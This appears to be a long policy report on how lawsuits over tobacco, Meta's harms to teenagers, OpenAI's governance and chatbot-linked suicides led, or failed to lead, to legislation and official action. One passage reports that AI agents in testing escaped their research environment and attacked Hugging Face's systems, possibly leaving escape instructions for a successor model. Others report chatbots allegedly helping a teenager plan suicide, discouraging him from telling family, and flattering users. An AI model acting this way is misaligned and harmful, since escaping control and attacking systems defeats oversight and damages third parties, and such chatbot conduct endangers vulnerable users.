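- They stopped paying film makers to show their products and cut back their sponsorship of events.
- They closed the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying group, and two research bodies that the states accused of spreading doubt about the dangers of smoking.
- They put internal documents from the lawsuits on public websites. Together with papers that Minnesota had obtained in its own case, these grew into an archive of millions of documents that researchers still use.

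The companies could still promote cigarettes in ways the agreement did not cover. Their marketing spending rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to more than $15 billion in 2003, most of it on discounts to shops and smokers. They also raised prices by 45 cents a pack when they signed, which probably reduced smoking more than the advertising limits did.

The settlement led to state legislation fairly quickly. If the companies that had signed lost customers to those that had not, a state's payments could shrink unless it passed a law requiring the non-signers to set money aside for future claims. The agreement included a model text, and all 46 states enacted such a law. These laws protected the states' income and shielded the big companies from cheaper competitors.

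Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in June 2009, more than ten years after the 1998 settlement. The idea predated the settlement, since the FDA had claimed this authority in 1996 in a rule restricting sales and marketing to minors. In 1997 the companies and the states agreed on a larger deal that would have confirmed the FDA's power in return for limits on smokers' lawsuits, but it needed an act of Congress. The companies turned against the Senate's version as it became more expensive for them, and the bill died in June 1998. The states and the companies then agreed on terms that did not need Congress, so the 1998 settlement gave the FDA no authority over tobacco.

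The Supreme Court lengthened the wait in 2000 when it ruled, 5 to 4, that the FDA had no authority over tobacco under existing law, so FDA regulation required a new statute. The Senate voted 78 to 15 for one in 2004, but House and Senate negotiators dropped it from the final bill. President George W. Bush's administration opposed another attempt in 2008. The states had less reason to press Congress because they had their settlement money and a financial interest in the companies' survival.

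The 2009 act does well on the citation test, though for a different case. Its findings cite a federal judge's 2006 ruling, after a long trial, that the companies were still marketing to young people and had increased their promotional spending after the settlement. Congress used these findings about the settlement's weaknesses to justify the act. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the act, and its rivals complained that new limits on advertising would lock in its lead. A federal appeals court upheld most of the act in 2012, which puts the tobacco litigation at level 4 on the outcome scale, although this came a decade after the settlement and other causes contributed.

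### Suing over design

Section 230 generally protects companies from liability for users' posts, so the social media plaintiffs sued over features the companies had built themselves, such as autoplay, notifications, public counts of "likes", and infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so the page never ends.

Courts test such a claim by asking where the company's alleged duty comes from. Section 230 applies if the company could meet the duty only by checking or removing users' posts, but it may not apply if the company could do so by building a safer product. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), for example, a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The parents said the filter had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast, a claim that did not depend on anything another user had posted.

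The line between design and content is harder to draw for a recommendation system. An algorithm that picks the next video is part of the company's design, but its output is a selection of other people's posts. The plaintiffs won in 2026 despite this ambiguity, but it limited what a judge was willing to order afterward.

### The March verdicts

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. In the first half of the case, from February 2 to March 24, 2026, a jury considered whether Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about the risks of its platforms. According to New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge told jurors to count the people under 18 who had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would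 not have used them if it had. The jurors counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. Meta's data showed an average of about 180,000 Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in the state each month.

Meta's internal documents did much of the work for the state:

- A test in June 2019 examined whom Instagram recommended to adults it had identified as grooming children, and found that 26% were teenagers.
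- In an October 2020 chat, an employee blamed the "People You May Know" feature for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules.
- A May 2020 presentation called "Teen Fundamentals" described the teenage brain as about 80% mature and explained how likes, comments and notifications kept teenagers coming back.
- A presentation from August 2022 estimated that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use.

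Meta could reply that any company that studies its own faults will produce documents like these, and that punishing companies for them discourages research. This argument has some merit, but the state also used the documents to show that Meta knew more than it told parents.

The second verdict came a day later in Los Angeles, where a 20-year-old Californian identified in court papers as K.G.M. had sued Meta and Google's YouTube. She had started watching YouTube at six and using Instagram at nine, and said the apps' design damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. Her lawyers showed jurors a 2018 Instagram presentation in which the company argued that to win with teenagers it "must bring them in as tweens", although its rules barred children under 13. Zuckerberg testified in person. The jury found both companies negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation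 and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta owed 70% of the total.

Six million dollars is trivial for either company, but K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, a test trial that helps both sides estimate what the remaining claims are worth. According to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), individuals and school districts were still pursuing thousands of similar lawsuits in late August.

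### What the New Mexico judge ordered

Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second half of the New Mexico case without a jury in May. The state now argued that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance that harmed the state as a whole. Meta compared itself to a factory that pollutes the air, arguing that a court can make the factory stop polluting and clean up but cannot close it or take over production. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and harm to children as the pollution.

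The scientific dispute was about whether social media causes teenagers' mental illness or only accompanies it. The state's health scientist estimated that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had one without social media. He relied partly on a 2023 survey of students, adjusting for other influences the survey measured. It is hard to tell from a single survey whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use it more. Meta's experts testified that the research did not prove causation. The judge found their approach too narrow and weighed all the evidence together, including doctors' testimony and warnings from the US surgeon general in 2023 and 2026. The court was therefore relying on a government agency's work, although the usual claim is that trials inform officials.

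On August 6, 2026, Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the damage, including $420 million for treatment. The state had proposed a 15-year plan, but he allowed five years because a longer plan would cover harms that did not yet exist. He cut the sum further because YouTube, TikTok and others shared the blame. Including the jury's penalty, Meta owed New Mexico $942 million.

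He also imposed five years of rules for Facebook and Instagram in the state. Meta may not recommend minors' accounts to adults they have no connection with, or let those adults message them. Teenagers can spend at most 90 hours a month on the two apps combined, and notifications stop overnight and during school hours, with exceptions such as messages from friends. Meta must prevent its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexual conversations with minors. It must file public progress reports twice a year, but Biedscheid refused to appoint an outside monitor because the state had not said clearly what the monitor would measure.

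He took many of these measures from Meta's own proposals and refused several of the state's most ambitious requests, including strict age verification, which he called "the key to making Meta's platforms safe for adolescents". The federal law on children's online privacy restricts the data Meta can collect to check a young child's age, and phone companies and app stores, which might know it, were not parties to the case. If Meta alone made it harder to sign up, children would move to its competitors. Biedscheid pointed out that parliaments, not courts in individual cases, had set such limits in Britain, the European Union and Australia.

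He left autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendation algorithms alone for similar reasons, even though he had found that they made the apps hard for many teenagers to put down. Because these features control how users see other people's posts, an order changing them might violate Section 230 or the First Amendment, so he ordered warnings and education instead. The design theory thus got the state past Section 230 in proving that Meta was responsible, but Section 230 still limited what the judge ordered Meta to change.

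Torrez took up the judge's suggestion about lawmakers. In the New Mexico Department of Justice's *New Mexico Wins Historic Court Judgment Against Meta*, he announced that he would seek a state law requiring age verification and called on Congress to act too. "Only a law can stop it from happening again," he said. The state legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027.

Meta said in March that it would appeal the jury's verdict. Under the August order, the five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, so the rules may not bind the company for some time. In October the state won a much larger penalty of $25 billion in a separate case over Meta's handling of user data. Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, report that experts think Meta has strong grounds to seek a reduction on appeal.

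### Meta's settlement with the states

Other states had sued Meta over the same features, accusing it of deceiving the public and of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. In June 2026 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, California, refused to end the case before trial. She also ruled that if the children's privacy law applied to Meta, the company had not complied with it.

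The trial, a bellwether for California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, began in mid-August. Jurors heard from two Meta whistleblowers, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, began his testimony late on August 25. He was due back the next morning, but the parties announced a settlement, according to Daily Journal. Zuckerberg never took the stand in Oakland, and he had also avoided testifying in the shareholders' privacy suit a year earlier. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) quotes Holly Grosshans of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, who praised the terms but would have preferred the trial to go on so that the public could hear more of what Meta knew.

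Reports give different totals for Meta's settlements because there were two agreements. The main one covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories and is worth up to $17.1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, bringing the total to about $18 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

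The amount Meta pays depends partly on its competitors. New Jersey's attorney general put the guaranteed minimum at $12.1 billion, as PPC Land notes. Meta owes most of the rest, about $5.3 billion by *The New York Times*' count, only if TikTok, Snap and YouTube also limit teenagers' use and settle with the states. Gonzalez Rogers asked how likely these conditional payments were. The conditions give the states a reason to seek matching terms from Meta's rivals, much as the tobacco agreement gave them a reason to pass laws against cigarette makers that had not signed.

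She still approved the deal for the 29 states in her court the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Most of its terms last ten years. By default, teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram for a total of two hours a day and can open only their messages and settings between midnight and 6 a.m. The apps hide like counts and restrict some filters that alter a person's appearance. A parent who supervises the account can change the settings, see how long the teenager spends on it, and receive an alert about repeated searches for suicide or eating disorders. Gonzalez Rogers worried about ways around these controls and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise them.

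An independent auditor can examine Meta's data and systems and interview its staff. The auditor reports to a committee of attorneys general from both parties and publishes summaries, which give the public more information than the technical committee in the Microsoft case did. The courts that enter the judgment can enforce or change it. Only the participating governments can sue over a breach, so a parent whose child gets around the limits cannot, but families and school districts keep their existing claims.

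The settlement goes further than the judge in New Mexico thought he could, and in places further than Congress has proposed to go.

| | New Mexico order | Meta's settlement | House and Senate bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Meta, for five years | Meta, mostly for ten years | Platforms across the industry |
| Checking ages | Better estimates, with proof of age when Meta suspects a user is under 13 | Age checks that an outside firm tests every year | No verification; the rules cover users a platform knows are minors |
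| Time limit | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day by default | None fixed; teenagers can limit features linked to compulsive use |
| Recommendations | No change to the algorithm | Option of a home feed that is not personalized | Option to turn personalization off |

The feed option may change little in practice. Jackson quotes Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University, who says that few people change default settings and that users tend to dislike the chronological feed on offer. She would have let users choose the topics and people they want to see.

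### The bills in Congress

The main Senate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, is older than the trials. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced it in February 2022, a few months after Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave journalists and Congress the company's internal research on teenagers. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, about a year and a half before the first of these cases went to trial, but the House never voted on it.

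The bill's central provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to design their services to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders, and anxiety or depression from compulsive use. The technology industry and free speech groups mostly oppose it. They argue that a company that might be liable for a teenager's depression would delete whole categories of posts, including useful ones about mental health. Supporters reply that the duty applies to design and requires very little. Dani Pinter, the chief legal officer of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an advocacy group, calls it "the very bare minimum".

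House Republicans had left the duty of care out of their own version in December 2025, before either trial began. Their Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act would instead require "reasonable" policies to prevent violence, sexual abuse, financial harm and drug sales. Its drafters doubted that a duty of care would survive in court, according to Roll Call's *Social media debate shaken up by Meta settlement* (2026). Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, negotiated a compromise with the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, and the House passed the bill by 267 votes to 117 in June 2026, three months after the verdicts. The verdicts may have won the bill some votes, but they did not settle the main disagreement. The Senate still wanted the duty of care, which left the bill's future uncertain (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces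 uncertainty after House passage*, 2026).

A Senate panel voted unanimously for the Senate bill on August 5 (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*), one day before the New Mexico order and three weeks before Meta's settlement. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. At the end of August, the Senate had not scheduled a floor vote. Each bill will expire when this Congress ends in January unless it becomes law first.

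Meta was also talking to Congress. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) has a photograph of Zuckerberg leaving Senate Majority Leader John Thune's office on March 26, two days after the New Mexico verdict and one day after the Los Angeles one. The meeting may have been about something else, but Meta had just lost two trials and had an obvious interest in what Congress did next, as Microsoft did in 1998.

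### Substitute or template

A large settlement might reduce the demand for legislation, since the most notorious company now has rules and the states have their money. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, seemed to anticipate this at a House subcommittee meeting on September 1, where she urged colleagues not to treat the outcome of a case as a reason to stop legislating. "A settlement binds one defendant, but it sets no standard for an industry," she said. Guthrie's committee also took the settlement as proof that comprehensive legislation was necessary. Roll Call's *Kids law needed beyond Meta settlement, backers say* (2026) reports that on the day of the announcement, Blackburn and Blumenthal called the terms a first step and asked Congress to pass their bill by the end of the year.

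The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that criticizes both bills, also wants a federal law, because a statute would treat families and companies more consistently than a series of lawsuits. So nobody prominent in the debate has argued that the settlement makes legislation unnecessary. The settlement could still weaken the push for a law by giving members of Congress who were never very interested an excuse to do something else. Stefan Turkheimer of the Rape, Abuse and Incest National Network, which supports legislation, warned that Congress was "running out of runway" before the midterm elections. The tobacco precedent fits this worry, since ten years passed without a law even with large Senate majorities in favor.

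The opposite view is that the settlement gives Congress a text to copy. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, told the September meeting that there might be "some things to codify" from it for every platform. Pinter thinks the case may also have helped members who had been unsure whether the platforms were responsible or the harm was an unavoidable part of life online. Meta (2026) described the terms as a "new industry standard" and urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt them. This would clearly serve Meta's interests, because its competitors would also have to send teenagers away after two hours. Philip Morris had a comparable reason to support the 2009 act.

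Civil liberties lawyers fear that Castor's idea will succeed. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said the attorneys general were trying "to do through a settlement agreement what they could not do through legislation". He likes the option to turn off personalized feeds, which gives people control over their own data, but fears that lawmakers will want to enact the other terms too. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thinks that checking every user's age before they can see certain speech is unconstitutional. She also expects more surveillance and fears that the limits on sexual content could lead to censorship of material on LGBTQ+ identity or reproductive health.

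Like critics of the tobacco agreement, they complain that the people affected had no say. Users can challenge a statute in court as a violation of free speech, but Ruane says it isn't clear that any of them can object when Meta agrees to restrict its users. Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer for families suing the platforms, accepts the description but rejects the criticism, saying "Private parties can do what they want." That is a fair account of contract law, but it fits an agreement with 47 state governments less well.

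Meta's settlement is also less useful as a template for legislation because a term Meta agreed to may not survive in court when a legislature imposes it on companies that did not agree. Cigarette makers agreed to give up billboards in their 1998 settlement, but when Massachusetts tried to ban outdoor tobacco advertising near schools and playgrounds by regulation, the companies sued. The Supreme Court struck the ban down in 2001, partly on free speech grounds, and the FDA later left a similar ban out of the marketing rule required by the 2009 act. Courts are already hearing challenges to state laws that resemble parts of Meta's settlement, with mixed results so far.

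The bills' contents so far give little support to the view that the settlement is a template for legislation. The Senate's 2024 text already included the option to turn off personalized recommendations and the protective default settings, so those can't have come from the settlement. The settlement's new terms, such as a daily time limit and age checks for everyone, were in neither bill in early September. If later drafts include them, that would be fairly good evidence that the lawsuits changed what Congress was willing to require.

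### Outcome levels

The comparison test is also a reason to be cautious about crediting the trials with any federal law that passes. Britain imposed duties on social media companies in 2023, and Australia passed a law in 2024 barring children under 16 from holding accounts, both without a trial like these. Several American states had passed laws limiting children's accounts or feeds before the March verdicts.

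The 2026 trials were at level 1 in early September because the House members had used the settlement in committee. The KIDS Act does not raise them to level 2, since its drafters had chosen its main terms before the trials started. Torrez's proposal has the strongest case for being a direct result, because it is meant to fill a gap the judge identified. It would bring the New Mexico case to level 2 once a legislator introduces it. The order and the settlement should be reported alongside the rating as rules for one company. They are stricter than anything Congress had enacted for social media by early September, and most of the settlement's terms will last until 2036 unless a court changes them.

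## What lawsuits have disclosed about AI companies, and how officials responded

Three months before Meta settled with the states in Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's Oakland courtroom, she presided over a trial in which another technology company's leaders did testify. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and a company he helped to found. The trial ran from April 27 to May 18, 2026, and probably revealed more about the inner workings of an AI company than any earlier lawsuit. Officials responded mostly with letters. By then, lawsuits over teenagers' conversations with chatbots had contributed to a state law, although they had produced few company documents. Copyright suits over pirated books had also helped lead to a Senate bill.

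### Musk's claim against OpenAI

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Musk gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. The next year OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, which soon took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. In October 2025 that arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it.

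Musk accused Altman, the chief executive, and Brockman, the president, of breach of charitable trust (misusing money given for a charitable purpose) and of enriching themselves unjustly. He accused Microsoft of helping them. According to Ostrovsky's *Musk’s Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI’s Struggles* (2026), he asked the court to undo the conversion and return about $150 billion to the nonprofit. He also wanted Altman removed.

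OpenAI answered that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew about its for-profit plans, and that he sued because he could not control the company. Musk also had a business reason to sue, because he had started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

### What the trial made public

In 2017, while the founders were arguing over OpenAI's structure, Brockman wrote in his private journal that "making the money for us sounds great and all", and in another entry he asked, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" Court filings made parts of the journal public in January 2026, and at the trial he had to read from it to the jury. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he also disclosed a stake in OpenAI worth about $30 billion.

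The journal is good evidence that Brockman thought about money, but weaker evidence that he broke a promise to Musk, who had similar ideas. According to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, Musk suggested during the same dispute that Tesla, his car company, absorb OpenAI. OpenAI's executives worried that he "could become a dictator".

The testimony about Altman concerned November 2023, when the board fired him for not being candid with it, then reinstated him within days. Former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley described their doubts about his truthfulness, and McCauley spoke of a "toxic culture of lying". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had given a deposition in October 2025 about a memo he wrote to the directors before the firing, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

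Sutskever also testified that most of the screenshots supporting the memo had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who briefly replaced Altman as chief executive. The memo and Murati's complaints therefore overlap and are not two independent accounts. Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person" on the stand. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, described him to the court as transparent, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*.

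The disclosures most useful to a regulator were about money. A court filing showed that Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which a coalition of campaign groups published in October 2026. The largest stake, about $1.7 billion, was in Helion, a nuclear fusion company that was negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. Taylor told the court that Altman had recused himself from the Helion discussions.

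Musk also admitted under oath at the trial that xAI "partly" trained its models on the output of OpenAI's. American officials and companies have accused Chinese developers of the same practice. Musk suggested that all AI companies do it, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Ostrovsky that he would be surprised if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind did.

### The judge's limit on testimony about AI risk

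Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to hear about the dangers of advanced AI because the founders had cited those dangers as a reason for making OpenAI a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers allowed little of this. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers before testimony began, according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*.

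The jury still heard some testimony about AI's risks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for Musk that the race among companies was a risk because whoever first built AI as capable as people would have a very large advantage. He also listed bias, job losses, misinformation and psychological harm to some chatbot users as risks. Musk said AI might surpass human intelligence within a year. But the jury did not have to decide whether any of this was true, so neither side had to test it thoroughly, and nobody had to produce a full account of OpenAI's safety work.

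The limit was a reasonable ruling on relevance, because a donor's claim depends on what the founders promised, what they did with the money and when he found out. But it meant that the public record on AI safety available to lawmakers came mainly from outside the trial. *The New Yorker* reported in April 2026, before the trial, that OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of advanced AI but had given it 1% or 2%. Former employees had told reporters in 2024 that the company rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model to launch it on schedule.

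### A verdict about the calendar

The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, leaving the decision to the judge, who adopted it the same day. She said the evidence for it was substantial enough that she had been prepared "to dismiss on the spot", The American Bazaar reports.

Musk filed the suit on August 5, 2024, and added Microsoft that November. The law gave him three years to sue over the charitable trust and two to sue over unjust enrichment. The jury therefore had to decide whether the harm he alleged had happened before August 5, 2021, for the trust claim, August 5, 2022, for the unjust enrichment claim, and November 14, 2021, for the claim against Microsoft. It found that the harm had happened before all three dates. Musk said he would appeal to the federal appeals court for the western states, where cases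 often take more than a year.

Because the case was decided on timing, it did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken the law. Ray Seilie, a trial lawyer, told Axios that it left open the central question of how much freedom a nonprofit has to restructure after making commitments to donors and the public. Legislators could not learn from the verdict whether existing law was adequate, as they could from the Microsoft ruling.

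Musk argued that the verdict lets people loot a charity if they can keep it quiet for a few years. That would be a serious gap if donors were the main enforcers, but state attorneys general have the primary job of protecting charitable assets, and those in California and Delaware had already dealt with OpenAI.

### What the House took from the trial

On May 8, during the trial, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman. Comer said the committee was investigating whether money from nonprofits was inflating the value of startups in which their executives held stakes, and that the results would inform possible legislation.

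The letter (House Oversight Committee, 2026) cites only one disclosure from the trial, through a Reuters article: Brockman owned stakes in two startups Altman had backed and a share of Altman's family fund. Most of the letter's other material comes from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation published on April 16, eleven days before the trial began. The *Journal* reported that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a price that would have multiplied Helion's value more than sixfold. Altman had invested $375 million of his own money in Helion in 2021.

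Lawsuits can bring old records to light, but they can also discourage people from making new ones. Comer repeated the *Journal*'s report that some OpenAI employees had stayed out of an internal chat channel about the Helion deal because they worried that their messages might end up in court. Google's deleted chats are a more extreme example of the same reaction.

Comer asked for a briefing from a company lawyer or similar officer and for documents about conflicts of interest, both by May 22. Some news reports incorrectly said that he had ordered Altman to testify. No hearing, report or bill appears to have resulted from the request by early December. The inquiry will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless the next committee takes it up.

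### The letter to the securities regulator

Republican attorneys general wrote to the SEC on May 12, asking it to examine OpenAI's filings with special care when the company sold shares to the public. The first reports named six of them, but the West Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* lists ten states, led by Montana. The attorneys general argued that index funds would have to buy the stock, making state pension funds "forced buyers", according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026).

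Here too the trial was at most a partial cause. The attorneys general relied on reports of the conflicts the *Journal* had already exposed. News of the court filing that put Altman's stakes at more than $2 billion came out on May 13, the day after they wrote.

OpenAI had filed confidentially for a public offering by June 8, according to Grinstein's *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (2026). The SEC reviews such drafts in private and publishes its correspondence with a company only after the offering, so the letter may have led to tougher questions that are not yet public. The agency does not appear to have replied publicly or announced an investigation in response.

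### The request to reopen California's agreement

EyesOnOpenAI, a nongovernmental coalition of dozens of labor, philanthropic and civic groups, relied most directly on the trial. It had campaigned against OpenAI's conversion for more than a year. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed in October 2025 not to oppose a revised plan. He said his office had won concessions to protect the charitable assets and make safety a priority (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

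In May 2026, in the trial's second week, the coalition asked him to revisit the deal. It argued from the trial record that OpenAI's leaders had judged its structure by what they stood to gain, that there was little sign of a proper accounting of the nonprofit's assets, and that Altman's text messages with two Microsoft executives raised doubts about the new board's independence (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). The coalition wanted an outside valuation of the assets and a review of the foundation's governance.

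Disclosure had close to the best chance of prompting official action here, because Bonta had legal authority, an existing agreement to enforce and a specific request from people who had read the evidence. Even so, he does not appear to have reopened the agreement. In its October report card, the coalition was still grading OpenAI against the original terms. The only governance change it credited was the September appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the foundation's board. The 2025 agreement had required OpenAI to add a director of this kind within a year, so the trial does not explain the appointment.

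Bonta did act against OpenAI for another reason. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their research environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape (Stanciuc, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, 2026). Fifteen states led by Iowa demanded an explanation. Bonta opened a formal investigation, served a subpoena in September, and sued in November. Within four months, the attack on Hugging Face had drawn a stronger official response than three weeks of testimony about governance had.

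### Florida's use of the evidence

James Uthmeier, Florida's Republican attorney general, has used the trial record more fully than any other official. On June 1, two weeks after the verdict, he sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of deceiving consumers about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) quotes Brockman's journal, McCauley's testimony, Sutskever's deposition and Altman's description of himself.

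State lawyers took the trial evidence from press reports and a published transcript and used it mainly to attack the executives' character and motives. They relied much more on the *New Yorker* article for the history of Altman's management. Without the trial, they would have had fewer memorable quotations but could probably have made all the same claims.

Their main allegations concern what ChatGPT said to users. A gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025 had asked it how many victims an attack would need to attract national attention. Uthmeier had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting before the trial started. For other cases, the state's lawyers drew on complaints that victims' families had already filed.

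### Two families and their chat logs

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, the company's service for talking to invented characters. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine of California sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death and discouraged him from letting his family see the signs. OpenAI replied that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

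Both families could describe the conversations in detail because they had their sons' chat histories. In the Facebook and Google cases, the key evidence was on the companies' servers, and the public saw it only after discovery and a fight over sealing. Chatbot users keep a copy of nearly everything the chatbot told them, so a family's complaint can make the central evidence public the day it is filed, although the family chooses which passages to quote and nobody has yet tested them.

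Families have much less evidence of what the company knew. They need discovery to find out whether employees had warned about such conversations or what tests they had skipped. Garcia's case got far enough to allow discovery. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which had hired Character's founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not disclose the terms, and no jury heard the case.

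The companies changed their products without waiting for a ruling. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. Character Technologies announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. Florida's lawyers object that OpenAI's controls work only if a family chooses to link a parent's account to the child's.

### California's companion chatbot law

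State Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat from the San Diego area, introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia's suit. The legislature passed it in September, two weeks after the Raines filed theirs, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13. It covers companion chatbots, which give humanlike answers and can meet a user's social needs. Since January 2026, companies that operate them have had to:

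- tell users that they are talking to software whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- keep and publish a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, including referral to a crisis service;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

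From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's suicide prevention office. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

SB 243 meets the attribution tests fairly well. The bill came after Garcia's complaint, Padilla cited Sewell's death in arguing for it, and Garcia campaigned alongside Padilla. The common-cause problem is also smaller than in the Facebook case. The country first heard about Sewell eight months after his death, because Garcia, his mother, sued. A major newspaper article appeared within a day of the filing.

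New York passed a similar law before any family had brought a prominent chatbot suit there, so a lawsuit in the same state wasn't necessary. The governor proposed the law in January 2025, and the state enacted it that May. It requires a procedure for suicidal users and regular reminders that the chatbot is not a person. But New York legislators had heard about the Florida suit, so the comparison cannot rule out its influence.

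Garcia's complaint didn't determine how strict the law would be. An earlier version of SB 243 would have banned unpredictable rewards designed to keep users engaged and required outside audits. Legislators removed both provisions, and Common Sense Media withdrew its support. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, saying it might in effect ban minors from using such chatbots. The parents' accounts made it hard for legislators to vote against any regulation, but were less useful for deciding whether to regulate warnings or the chatbot's design.

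### Congress and the attorneys general

Garcia, Matthew Raine and a mother from Texas testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on September 16, 2025, three weeks after the Raines sued. Six weeks later, Senators Josh Hawley, who chaired the subcommittee, and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. It would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors, require age verification, and make it a crime to offer minors chatbots that encourage suicide or sexual conduct. Hawley had also joined Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, on the AI LEAD Act. Unlike the RISE Act, which would protect developers, that bill would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs.

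Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Both came after the complaints and the hearing, and their sponsors promoted them alongside bereaved parents, so the suits deserve more credit for these bills than the Meta trials do for the Kids Online Safety Act. But Hawley and Blumenthal were already critics of the industry and would probably have written a bill about chatbots and children anyway, though perhaps not that autumn.

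The FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies and Meta, to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots. It issued the orders on September 11, 2025, five days before the parents testified. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 about its treatment of minors, its handling of data and its chatbot's tendency to flatter users. The New Mexico judge's August order restricted Meta's chatbots as well, though only as part of a case about social media.

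Florida's attorney general has drawn on a complaint that has not been tested in court. Uthmeier's lawyers quote at length from the Raines' complaint, including its excerpts from Adam's conversations. They also quote from a suit that the widow of a Florida State victim had filed three weeks earlier. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Uthmeier has since proposed legislation that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. The state legislature's next regular session begins in March 2027.

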